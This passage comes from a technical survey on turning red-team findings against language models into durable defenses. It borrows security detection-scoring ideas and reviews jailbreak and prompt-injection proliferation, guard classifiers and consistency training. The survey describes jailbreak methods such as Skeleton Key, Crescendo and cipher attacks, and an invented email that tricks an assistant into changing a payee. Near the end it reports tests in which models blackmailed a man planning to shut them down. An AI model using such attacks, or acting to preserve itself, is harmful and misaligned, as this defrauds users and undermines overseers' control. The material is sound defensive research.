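Adding useless entries to a set of attacks can raise its diversity score. If someone adds 20 nonsense strings, all unlike one another, to the file of 100 findings, its Vendi score rises from 1.18 to about 2.97, although the strings are of no use for building a defense. Friedman and Dieng acknowledge this limit and say that their score needs to be paired with a measure of quality. For attacks, diversity should at least be calculated only over those that succeed. Zhao and colleagues do this and also require the attacker's text to be fluent.

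An attacker can learn to exploit a classifier's mistakes, so an attack that one classifier counts as a success may not have worked. When Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a second classifier, the attack success rate of the attacker rewarded mainly for harm fell sharply, so the first classifier had probably counted many failed attacks as successes. A team can guard against this by having a different judge, preferably a person, check a sample from each group of attacks.

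Realism is harder to judge. An attack may work even though no real attacker would try it, and training on many such attacks could waste effort or increase over-refusal. But a red team hopes to find unusual attacks before anyone else does, and a filter that keeps only familiar-looking attacks would remove them. A sensible compromise is to keep attacks that an attacker could carry out with the access the system gives, and to use incident counts to set their weight. In the payee case, an odd but readable email that changes the payee belongs in the file even if no supplier has ever sent one like it. An attack that requires editing the assistant's system prompt does not belong, because an outsider cannot do that.

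## How do security teams record attacks so that detections outlast them?

Long before anyone attacked a chatbot, cybersecurity teams were describing attacks so that others could defend against them. They first listed the traces that attackers leave. Attackers can easily change most of these, so many teams now also try to describe behavior that is harder to change. Much of this work carries over to red-team findings, but it depends on attacks having steps that the attacker can't skip, which attacks made of words often lack.

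### Indicators and their expiry dates

An indicator is a concrete trace of an attack, such as the address of a server the attacker used. *Indicators of Compromise* (Paine and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes how defenders use indicators. An analyst finds one in logs or captured malware, judges how far to trust it, and shares it. Other defenders add it to the lists their firewalls and antivirus programs check against. A match may start an investigation that uncovers more indicators. Defenders remove the indicator when it is no longer relevant.

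Companies sell threat-intelligence feeds, which are regular supplies of indicators, and researchers and governments offer free ones. Feeds appeal mainly because they are cheap to use. A small manufacturer without a security team can load the indicators that a larger business partner has collected and get basic protection against known attackers. An indicator is most useful when it comes with context, such as who used it, at what stage of the attack, when it was last seen and how long it should stay valid. The recipient can then decide whether to log it, watch it or block it. Paine and colleagues observe that people remove more of this context when they share with large groups or with members they don't trust. A jailbreak shared without a date or a model version lacks the same kind of context.

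Sources disagree about whether every indicator expires. Paine and colleagues recommend removing indicators at the end of their life to limit false alarms, and note that automated systems can also lower their confidence in an indicator gradually. *End of Life of an Indicator of Compromise (IOC)*, from the industrial security company Dragos, argues that an indicator doesn't necessarily have an end of life. The answer probably depends on the kind of indicator. A file hash matches only that file, so an old hash causes almost no false alarms, but an internet address may belong to an innocent customer of the same hosting company next month. In red-team work, a rule that blocks one long attack word for word is like the hash and can stay in place for years. A rule that blocks a short phrase is more like the address and needs a review date, because honest users may start to write the phrase too.

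Defenders can also search old logs for a new indicator to find break-ins they missed. An AI company could do the same with a new red-team finding, if its privacy rules allow, to learn whether anyone had already used the attack.

### The Pyramid of Pain

In February 2013, the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group it called APT1. SecurityWeek welcomed the 3,000 indicators that came with it but warned that they would be short-lived. In response to the report, Bianco (2013) complained in *The Pyramid of Pain* that almost nobody was using indicators effectively. Defenders were discussing the long list of domain names and largely ignoring an appendix on the behavior of more than 40 of the group's tools. Bianco ranked types of indicator by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders detect and block them.

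| Level, from the bottom up | Example | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash values | The hash of a malicious file | Change one bit of the file |
| IP addresses | The numerical address of the attacker's server | Switch to another address, with very little effort |
| Domain names | The name of a website that the malware contacts | Register and host a new name, then wait up to a day or two for it to work everywhere |
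| Network and host artifacts | An unusual label that a tool attaches to its web requests | Work out what gave the tool away, then reconfigure or recompile it |
| Tools | A program for cracking passwords | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) | Taking stored login credentials from one computer and reusing them | Learn new behavior, or give up |

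An indicator's level depends on how the defender matches it. An ordinary hash changes completely when one bit of the file changes, but similar files have similar fuzzy hashes, so Bianco would place fuzzy hashes near the level of tools.

Detection at the higher levels also demands more of the defender. Paine and colleagues point out that false alarms usually increase toward the top, since harmless software may behave like an attack. They add that detecting behavior takes better-trained analysts. The ranking is based on experience, and ten years after Bianco's post, Paine and colleagues still called for research into the trade-offs among pain for the attacker, fragility and precision.

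They also argue that the fragile indicators at the bottom are still worth using. An attacker may not bother to change a file, and a defender who hasn't blocked its hash then misses an easy chance to stop the attack. Some attackers are also less able or less inclined to adapt than others.

One of their case studies combines robust and fragile indicators. Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for authorized break-in tests that real attackers also use, and its users can easily change how its network traffic looks. But defenders can recognize its control servers by how they respond to certain requests, then download each server's settings and extract new addresses to block. The addresses need regular refreshing, but Paine and colleagues report from their own work protecting public bodies that blocking them disrupts attacks. A red team could do something similar by adding the exact text of a newly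 worded email to a block list the same day a detector of false authority catches it.

### Why a technique label is not coverage

Teams need common names for behavior to record the top of the pyramid consistently. Many use ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behavior from the US nonprofit MITRE. In ATT&CK, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as finding out what is on a network, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The tactic in a red-team finding is therefore closer to an ATT&CK technique. Each technique has a number, so two teams can tell that they have seen the same behavior even if the attackers used different tools.

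ATLAS is MITRE's counterpart for attacks on AI systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research group that works with companies, has helped add techniques, countermeasures and case studies to it through a project called Secure AI. ATLAS labels prompt injections by whether a user types them or they arrive in outside material. These labels describe the route, so the fake supplier's email and one that appeals to an emergency would share a label. A curator would need to add a finer label for the tactic.

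Labels can also overstate how much a defense covers. Security teams often show their coverage on a chart of ATT&CK techniques, with a green square for every technique that has a detection rule. In *Beyond the Heatmap*, Feffer (2026) proposes instead counting implementations, the distinct ways to carry out a technique. For example, an attacker can make Windows run a program at a set time through the command line, through the scripting language PowerShell, or by editing the registry, the database that holds Windows' settings. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, coverage of that technique is 2/8, even though its square is green. Counting the categories covered in a red-team taxonomy has the same flaw.

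SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) tests detection rules on pairs of tools that work in the same way. A rule that catches only one of the two relies on details of that tool rather than the behavior they share, which is the security version of the transfer gap.

According to Google Cloud Community's *From Text to Telemetry*, version 18 of ATT&CK made its detection advice more detailed by dividing the advice for a technique among specific behaviors, each with its own identifier. But a rule with the right label may still never fire. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* cites the security vendor CardinalOps, which found that an average of 13% of companies' detection rules could never fire because of faults such as missing log fields. A monitoring rule for an AI agent could fail in the same way if it reads a field that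 the agent's tools never fill in, so each new rule needs at least one replay of the attack it is meant to catch.

### Scoring a rule by what it depends on

Summiting the Pyramid, a project that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense launched in 2023, turns Bianco's idea into a score for individual detection rules. The score estimates how much effort an attacker needs to evade the rule. It consists of a number from 1 to 5, based on what the rule looks for, and a letter, based on where the data come from.

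| Level | What the rule depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Values that are trivial to change | A file name or hash |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings | Commands that only this tool understands |
| 3 | A tool that was already on the system | Options of Windows' own task-scheduling program |
| 4 | Some implementations of a technique | An event that Windows logs for most newly scheduled tasks |
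| 5 | Every implementation of the technique | Registry entries that every newly scheduled task creates |

For data from a computer, the letters are A for applications, U for user mode (ordinary operating-system activity) and K for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Attackers can sometimes avoid application and user-mode logs by calling the kernel directly. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) introduced version 2, which added separate letters for network traffic. Version 2 rates data from a message's header above its contents, because attackers can disguise the contents.

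Most rules combine several conditions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Combining Observables* gives the arithmetic, where *R* is the level:

*R(A and B) = min( R(A), R(B) )*

*R(A or B) = max( R(A), R(B) )*

An attacker can evade a rule that requires both conditions by avoiding whichever one is easier, but has to avoid both if either is enough to raise the alarm.

The project's main worked example, in *How to Score Resistance to Adversary Evasion Over Time*, is a rule for detecting Cobalt Strike by its named pipes, which programs on a Windows computer use to exchange data. The rule raises an alarm when a program creates a pipe whose name matches one of about two dozen patterns from Cobalt Strike configurations, unless the name is on a list of exclusions.

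The score takes four steps:

1. The data come from Sysmon, a monitoring tool that records new pipes through a component in the kernel. This puts the rule in column K.
2. Attackers can rename their pipes with little effort, and some of the names already imitate those of Windows services. The name patterns are therefore at level 1. The exclusions cover pipes that belong to Windows itself, which are harder for an attacker to manipulate, so they get level 3.
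3. Any one pattern is enough for a match, and the highest of many 1s is still 1. The rule also requires that no exclusion applies, so its level is the lower of 1 and 3.
4. The final score is 1K.

The rule has the best kind of data but still gets the lowest level because it uses them to look up names. Adding another hundred names wouldn't raise that level. The same is true of a list of known jailbreaks, which may become more useful as it grows but still depends on wording.

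Attackers use a program called AdFind to list the users and computers on a company's network. The original rule for detecting it looks for a program file named "adfind.exe" together with commands specific to AdFind. The commands are at level 2, but an attacker can rename the file in seconds, so the rule scores 1U. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense raises the score to 2U by replacing the file name with the original name stored inside the program. An attacker has to recompile the program or edit its bytes to change that name. The new rule would still miss any other tool that does the same job.

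*How to Build a Robust Detection* uses scheduled tasks to show how a rule can detect more than individual tools. It lists the ways to schedule a task and looks for traces that appear whichever one the attacker chooses. Every new task creates entries in two places in the registry, so a rule that watches for them scores 5K. But ordinary software updates and administrators create the same entries, so the rule would overwhelm analysts with alarms. The project instead chooses an event that Windows logs when someone schedules a task through the usual programs but not when someone edits the registry directly. This rule scores only 4A, and it deliberately misses direct registry edits to reduce false alarms.

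The remaining false alarms need exclusions, which attackers can use to avoid detection. Excluding approved tasks by the program they run is safer than excluding them by name, because attackers can give their own tasks any name, while the listed program is the one Windows runs. The project starts with one exclusion, for an Adobe program in a folder that an attacker can't change without special permissions. It also advises teams to keep their exclusions secret, even though many detection rules are public, and to review them regularly, for instance every six months.

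The project acknowledges that the scores depend on logs that nobody has tampered with, leave out the resources needed to run a rule, and can change when software changes. The scores are also expert judgments about effort, and none of these examples includes a measurement of how often real attackers evade the rule before and after its revision.

### When the same behavior may be innocent

Some behavior looks the same whether an intruder or an employee is responsible. *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025) added a method for these cases, which Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar (2025), in *Ambiguous Techniques*, explain. They call a technique ambiguous if its visible traces aren't enough to determine intent. Looking up a computer's network settings is one example. A better log of this action wouldn't help, so the defender needs context:

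- **Peripheral context** comes from outside the network, such as a warning that a certain group is attacking banks.
- **Chain context** is what else happened before, during or after the action.
- **Technique context** covers details of the action itself, including who did it, with what privileges, at what time and on which system.

Defenders can combine these clues in two ways. Direct correlation requires every event in a set to occur and suits a known campaign or tool, especially if each step depends on the one before. Loose correlation raises an alarm when enough different suspicious events involve the same user or computer. Feffer and colleagues found that the drawbacks of enforcing a strict order of events often outweigh the benefits.

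The invented payee case is ambiguous in this sense, because honest suppliers do change banks. A loose rule might use four clues: the assistant changed the payee within minutes of opening an outside email, it did so at night, the supplier had never changed its details before, and a large invoice was due. If any three were present, the change could go to an employee for approval. A genuine change of bank might still set off the rule, but that would lead to a phone call rather than a missed payment.

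Context also requires suitable logs. *Context to Confidence* (Cunningham and Feffer, 2026) rates log sources on six measures: how precise they are, how much data they produce, how quickly events appear in them, how hard they are to evade, how many implementations they cover, and how much they reveal about intent. An assistant's own summary of its work would score badly on evasion, because an injected email that misleads the assistant may also affect what it reports. The accounting software's log doesn't have this weakness, so using it instead of the summary is like moving from column A toward column K.

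### What carries over to attacks made of words

The five levels at which a team can state the lesson of a finding match the security levels roughly as follows.

| Level of the lesson | Closest counterpart in security | How an attacker escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string | File hash | Changes one character |
| Paraphrase | Fuzzy hash | Has a language model rewrite the text in a different form |
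| Tactic | Technique, or some of its implementations | Finds another way to persuade the model |
| Attack family, grouped by route | Route of entry, such as email | Gets the text to the model another way |
| Principle | Behavior common to every implementation | Reaches the goal without breaking the principle |

Based on this comparison, curators should label each finding by technique, so that a new wording isn't mistaken for a new attack. They should also give each detection rule a review date and keep string rules as a fast first layer. Regular expressions, which match patterns of characters, can help that layer catch slightly more attacks.

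But the pyramid's upper levels matter largely because attackers blocked there lose days or weeks to finding, writing and learning new tools. A language model can paraphrase an attack in seconds, and the attacker needs no new skill, so a defense against paraphrases gains less than a fuzzy hash does in Bianco's ranking.

Language also has no equivalent of the registry entry that Windows must create to schedule a task. No particular word or phrase has to appear in every text that misleads a model. An attacker who can't claim authority can appeal to an emergency instead, so a detector that recognizes one tactic perfectly is at level 4 at best.

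For agents, the step an attacker can't avoid comes later, when the agent acts. However the supplier's email is worded, the fraud fails unless the assistant changes the payee in the accounting software. A rule that detects that change is at level 5 for this payload, and like the registry rule it produces false alarms. The advice on exclusions applies here too. Skipping the alarm when the email mentions a manager's approval would be a mistake, because the attacker writes the email. A much safer exclusion covers changes the employee has confirmed in the accounting software.

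Jailbreaks are harder to characterize because the attacker usually wants only text. Every successful jailbreak must produce a harmful reply, so a classifier that screens replies doesn't need to recognize the tactic. But the attacker can ask for the reply in a form the classifier handles badly. The closest equivalent to a kernel log may be the model's activations, since very different jailbreaks shifted them in a similar way in experiments by Yu and colleagues.

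People have begun to write shareable rules for such attacks. The Sigma project, which maintains a widely used open format for detection rules, lists Agent Threat Rules, an open format for threats to AI agents. A common format makes rules easier to exchange and compare, but it doesn't make them harder to evade. A list of hostile phrases would be at level 1 in any format. In *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the center similarly concluded from 144 Sigma security rules that mapping rules to a shared vocabulary reveals little about their quality. Publishing rules also lets attackers read them. *How to Build a Robust Detection* assumes that they will, so a fair test of a published prompt rule would use attackers who have seen it.

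An analyst can score the named-pipe rule by reading it and seeing that it depends on names, but nobody can read the parameters of a neural network used as a guard classifier and list the conditions under which it raises an alarm. A curator has to find out what the classifier depends on by attacking it with examples that keep the tactic and change everything else.

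## How can a few findings be expanded to cover a whole class of attacks?

Examples that keep an attack's tactic and change everything else can train a guard classifier as well as test it. Red teams rarely have enough of them, because a new attack may turn up in only one or two conversations. Proliferation addresses this shortage by having a language model generate many variants of an observed attack as training data for the defense. In the payee case, every variant would claim an authority that its writer lacks, but the supplier, wording and request would differ.

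### Rapid Response

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced proliferation for jailbreaks. Attackers had broken even strong defenses within hours of their release, so the researchers proposed watching for new jailbreaks and quickly blocking the whole class each one belongs to. They tested this on six attack strategies and kept a variant of each out of training as a harder test.

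| Strategy | How it works | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A second model rewrites the request until it succeeds | Also disguises individual words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request inside another task | Uses a different task |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to change its rules | Adds a second kind of pressure |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of compliance | Uses more examples |
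| Crescendo | Leads up to the request over several turns | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses a different code |

The defenses saw only a few successful examples of each strategy, and in the hardest setting just one. The researchers had Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, write 1,000 variants per strategy. For each variant, the model summarized how the observed attack worked, then wrote a similar attack for a different harmful request. Five defenses used the results, together with harmless user queries:

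- a guard classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on the variants;
- regular expressions, which a language model wrote and revised until they matched the attacks but not the harmless queries;
- a simpler classifier that works on embeddings;
- a guard classifier that sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each new input;
- a short reminder of the model's principles, which the system adds to the user's prompt.

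With one example per strategy, fine-tuning the guard classifier cut the attack success rate (ASR) by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on the unseen variants. Regular expressions cut the ASR by a factor of more than 15 on the original strategies, but they lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants because they match wording, which most of those variants change.

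Both tests measure transfer within a strategy. The guard had trained on all six strategies, so the results don't show how it would handle a seventh. The harmful requests in the tests were new, but they came from AdvBench, which is so repetitive that some probably reworded requests from the training set. The tests were also static, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method may find ways around it.

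Fine-tuning barely increased the guard's refusals of harmless queries, but this was an easy test of over-refusal. The queries came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, filtered to remove inappropriate content, so few would have looked like jailbreaks. The researchers also set the guard's threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level.

### Why variants help and copies don't

Generating a thousand variants of one attack is compatible with deduplication, because variants add variety that exact copies don't. Peng and colleagues compared a guard fine-tuned with 1,000 variants of one observed attack to a guard fine-tuned with repeated copies of that attack, keeping the training sets the same size. The average attack success rate (ASR) across both tests was 12% with copies and about 1.3% with variants. Since the amount of data was the same, the improvement came from the differences between the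 examples.

Variants help when they differ in things the defense should ignore. A guard trained on a thousand copies of one attack can't learn whether the topic or the trick makes it an attack, because both predict the label equally well. If the topic varies across examples, only the trick still predicts the label. In the payee case, variants that change only the supplier's name would add little after the first few.

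It makes sense to remove near-duplicates before generating variants. Otherwise, 40 copies of one email could turn into 40,000 variants and swamp every other finding. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the same number of variants for each strategy.

Using a stronger generator helped less than producing more variants. Switching from the weakest generator (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) cut the fine-tuned guard's ASR by about 40%, but the improvement was uneven and the other defenses gained little. One likely reason is that even a small model can fit a new request into an existing pattern. Peng and colleagues also suggest that a generator's own safety training may interfere with producing variants, an effect that general capability measures would not capture.

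However, one of the two comparisons starts with no variants, while the other presumably starts with 1,000 variants from the weakest generator, by which point most of the improvement had already happened. The results support generating many variants, but they don't show that the generator's quality is unimportant.

### Rapid response in production

Later work has strengthened the case for updating defenses often. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Meta's Llama Guard that blocked 72% of plainly unsafe prompts but only 50%, 20% and 12% of three kinds of jailbreak that it hadn't been trained on. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a fixed classifier eventually becomes ineffective as jailbreaks change. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted the Rapid Response method in its stricter AI Safety Level 3 safeguards.

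*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a system in use. The system, SESG, updates a small guard classifier at the Chinese security company Sangfor. When staff confirm that a new jailbreak technique is getting through, they supply a description and at least 30 examples. A language model turns these into general rules for rewriting text in the same style. It then applies the rules to plain requests covering ten categories of harm and to harmless requests. Each round produces about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless. Retraining the guard takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work.

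The table shows three of these techniques. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when the guard misses harmful inputs or blocks harmless ones. The "before" figures are for the guard just before the round that dealt with each technique. The last two columns come from published attacks that the researchers reproduced for testing and did not use in training.

| Technique | Customer traffic, before | Customer traffic, after | Published attack, before | Published attack, after |
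|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 74.8 | 94.0 |
| Role-play | 87.3 | 98.4 | 88.6 | 98.0 |
| Mathematical symbols | 68.7 | 97.0 | 77.3 | 92.4 |

Each round of training clearly improved the guard against examples of the same technique from another source, but the guard gained much less against techniques it had not yet trained on. Its score on mathematical symbols rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over the five earlier rounds, then rose another 28 points in the round that trained on them. Training on classical Chinese raised the role-play score by less than three points. Proliferation seems to cover a class of attacks well once someone has found an example of it, but someone still has to find each new class.

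The harmless training examples mattered as much as the attacks. The original guard caught 97.4% of harmful role-play requests but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After training on role-play, it caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked only 1.7% of the harmless ones. Almost all of the improvement came from the guard learning that role-play isn't harmful in itself. These results come from the company's own test sets, and nobody tested the updated guard against attacks adapted to it.

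### Recombining tactics from real conversations

Both of these methods start from a known attack technique. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) instead collected tactics from two large public sets of chatbot conversations and recombined them. This covers combinations nobody has tried yet, although it still depends on tactics people have used.

The researchers selected about 16,850 prompts that a moderation tool had linked to harmful content and that drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. They read around 200 of these and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through all the prompts, separated the plain request from the tactics that disguised it, and described any tactic that wasn't on the list. It recorded 105,438 uses of tactics, an average of about six per prompt.

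Many of the tactics were the same but had different names, so the researchers compared embeddings of their definitions and grouped them into 5,688 clusters, using a similarity threshold of 0.75. In samples of 500 prompts, three existing safety training datasets each yielded 66 to 84 clusters.

WildTeaming generates a new attack by picking several tactics at random and having a language model apply them to a plain harmful request. Two filters then remove results that have drifted off topic or are no longer harmful. The gain over PAIR, another automated attack method, was mainly in variety. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, WildTeaming found at least one working attack for 93.1% of requests, compared with 94.3% for PAIR. When the researchers averaged the success rates for finding between one and five clearly different attacks on the same request, WildTeaming scored 88.1% and PAIR 59.5%.

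They used the method to build WildJailbreak, a training set of 262,000 prompts with replies. It has four types of prompt: direct harmful requests, direct harmless requests that sound risky, harmful jailbreaks, and harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Each jailbreak combines two to seven tactics.

To see what each type contributes, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. HarmBench again represents direct requests, and DAN represents jailbreaks written by people. The last two columns use new examples from WildJailbreak.

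| Safety data added | HarmBench ASR | DAN ASR | WildJailbreak ASR | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7% | 36.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Direct requests only | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-like prompts only | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |

When trained without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. XSTest, a standard test of over-refusal, would have missed this because its harmless requests are all direct. The refusal rate on XSTest was 10.0% without the harmless examples and 8.8% with them. A team therefore needs harmless prompts that use the same tactics as the attacks, for both training and testing.

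The harmless examples may also have made the model safer. DAN's attack success rate was 14.0% with all four types and 36.7% with harmful prompts alone. Perhaps seeing both kinds helped the model learn what makes a prompt harmful, but the partial training sets were presumably smaller, and the table has only one run for each.

Training on direct requests did little against WildJailbreak's attacks, while training on jailbreak-like prompts cut the attack success rate on HarmBench to about a third of its original level. Training on either kind gave only partial protection against the other, so the model needed both. Adding 2,000 safety examples to 150,000 general ones brought a large improvement, but getting more than 95% of the responses right took up to 60,000 safety examples. These are 2024 results on an old model, and newer models may need different amounts.

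### Training a model to disregard the wrapper

Proliferation applies the same attack technique to new requests, while consistency training keeps the request and changes the technique. It trains the model to behave the same way on a plain prompt and on a version of that prompt inside an attack. For a jailbreak, the plain prompt is a harmful request that the model already refuses. For a prompt injection, it is the user's task without the injected text.

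Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, compared two forms of this training on five small open models that reason in writing before they answer. Output training teaches the model to reproduce its original reasoning and reply to the plain prompt when it sees the attack. Activation training instead compares the numbers inside the model just before it starts to write. Its loss for one pair of prompts is

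*L = Σ ‖ h(attack prompt) − h₀(plain prompt) ‖²*

Here *h* denotes the activations of the model being trained, and *h₀* denotes those of the original model, which stays fixed. The sum covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts share at the end, typically about six, which mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's turn begins. Unlike the activation-based methods for adversarial training, this method requires real attack prompts, but it doesn't require anyone to write correct responses.

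For jailbreaks, the researchers used about 100 pairs per model, either made with PAIR or taken from existing PAIR attacks, plus 100 harmless requests. For injections, they used 500 pairs and 500 harmless requests. They then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. The table gives the share of test cases in which the attacker succeeded at least once in 40 attempts for jailbreaks or eight for injections. Without a defense, the attacker succeeded in 88% to 100% of cases. Ranges mark places where the paper gives two figures.

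| Model | Jailbreaks, output training | Jailbreaks, activation training | Injections, output training | Injections, activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36% | 14% | 81% | 63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 0% | 94% | 59% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 15% | 0% | 42–43% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1% | 1% | 57% | 37% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 57% | 33% | 98–100% | 96–100% |

Activation training did as well or better in every row except for injections on Phi-4-reasoning. The jailbreak results are impressive for a defense built from about 100 pairs. But the attacker also started from PAIR-style examples, so its attacks may have resembled those in the training data.

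Static tests made both methods look far better against injections than they were. On Qwen3-8B, output training cut the attack success rate to 4% or less on three sets of fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 94% of cases. Part of this gap comes from counting a case as a success if any of eight attempts worked, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The injections in the adaptive tests were also simple, as they only had to make the reply start with a certain word. The researchers did not test agents that use tools.

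In another experiment, Shah and colleagues replaced a defended model's reasoning with reasoning that favored complying with a jailbreak. Activation-trained models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most output-trained models complied. Activation training had apparently made refusal the likely outcome before the reasoning began.

However, activation training lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points in the jailbreak experiments, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 points for output training. All the harmless training examples were plain requests, so, given the WildJailbreak results, these models might refuse many harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The researchers did not measure this.

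### The loop behind ChatGPT Atlas

All these methods need someone to supply an attack first. OpenAI automated that step too for its Atlas browser agent. In the December 2025 version, the attacking model sends a draft of each injection to a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, then revises the draft, often several times, before finalizing it. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage. The company says its attacker found strategies that had not come up in its human red teaming or in outside reports.

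OpenAI prioritizes attacks that currently succeed when it retrains the agent, and it can also include techniques from real attacks. Its fixes outside the model can still protect users if the retrained agent falls for a reworded attack.

Training a guard on its current failures is efficient, but leaving out all the easy examples can hurt its performance. When Ming and colleagues trained their guard only on role-play examples that the original guard misclassified or classified with low confidence, its F1 score was 89.4. Adding back some of the easy examples raised the score to 98.4, about the same as training on all 4,000 examples. Nearly half of the generated examples were therefore unnecessary.

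OpenAI's post doesn't report how the retrained agent handled attack families left out of training, attacks by people who had studied the new version, or harmless emails that resemble injections. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that in June 2026 outside researchers still got past the guardrails of Atlas and other AI browsers.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports results from a later version of this approach. OpenAI trained an attacker, also called GPT-Red, alongside a varied group of defending models, and then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's newest model. On OpenAI's hardest test of what it calls direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time against the older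 GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's own direct injections. The test environments were left out of training, so the result shows transfer to new settings. But GPT-Red had also supplied the training data, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would do against a different attacker. OpenAI reports that its tests found no loss of general ability and no increase in over-refusal, but it gives no numbers for either.

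### When variants share the generator's habits

A defense that trains on generated attacks may learn to recognize the generator's writing style instead of how the attack works. Trained attackers make this problem worse because they tend to produce only a few kinds of attack. In the Rapid Response experiments, Llama wrote the attack variants while people wrote the harmless queries, so the guard could partly separate the two by style. The guard still caught attacks produced by other tools, but some of those tools also use language models to write.

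In the WildJailbreak experiments, the model's attack success rate before safety training was similar on WildJailbreak and DAN, at 71.0% and 66.0%. After training, it was 1.7% on new attacks from the same generators but 14.0% on DAN. Some of that gap probably reflects patterns specific to the generators, though DAN prompts may also use tactics that are rare in WildJailbreak.

Using the same generators for both harmful and harmless examples helps keep their style from revealing the label. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* and SESG both do this, each with more than one generator. But even when Wu and Wei had a single model write both halves of their pairs, some words still appeared far more often in the harmful halves.

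SESG offers the best evidence that a defense can learn more than its generators' style, because it improved on real customer traffic and on attacks from other research groups. Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without engineers taking over. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, where two attempts failed because the generators wrote that language poorly. A red team is likely to have the same problem with any attack that its generator can't reproduce well.

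Generators also make mistakes that are easy to miss. Peng and colleagues show a variant that was supposed to ask for a weapon but instead asked for a device to warn the neighborhood of an emergency. If such a request stays in the data as an attack, the guard learns to block harmless prompts. WildTeaming's two filters check for this kind of drift, and SESG checks each label against criteria written for that threat. Proliferation also multiplies deliberate tampering, as the attacks in *Rapid Poison* demonstrate, so a team should vet each finding before expanding it.

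Teams can also start from a written rule instead of a finding, as in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, but a language model still has to write the variants. In either case, the test set should include human-written attacks that no generator has reworded.

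## Do principles transfer better than examples?

If an assistant follows the principle that an email can't authorize a payment, it will resist new excuses as well as recorded ones. But it has to learn the principle from text, and it may learn it as narrowly as it learns a list of attacks. Developers have tried adding reasons to examples, training models on the rules themselves, and generating examples from written rules.

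### Adding reasons to examples

The most direct comparison comes from a study of models that misbehaved without an attacker. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, a model working as an agent learned from emails that a man planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and some models blackmailed him.

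In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would fix this problem and not just teach the model to pass the test. Before any extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across their three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on situations much like the tests. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 responses in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%.

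The researchers then generated a new set of responses with instructions added to the system prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant resisted the temptation in both sets, but it explained its ethical reasons more often in the new one. Training on the new set cut the rate to about 3%. This was the best result from several prompts, so it may slightly overstate the improvement.

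Another dataset had much less in common with the tests. In it, a user faces the dilemma and asks the assistant for advice. For example, a security engineer at a power company asks whether automated defenses should be able to act with less human approval. The assistant gives a careful answer that fits Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data added | Amount | Misbehavior in the three tests |
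|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behavior with reasons | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind, with reasons | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

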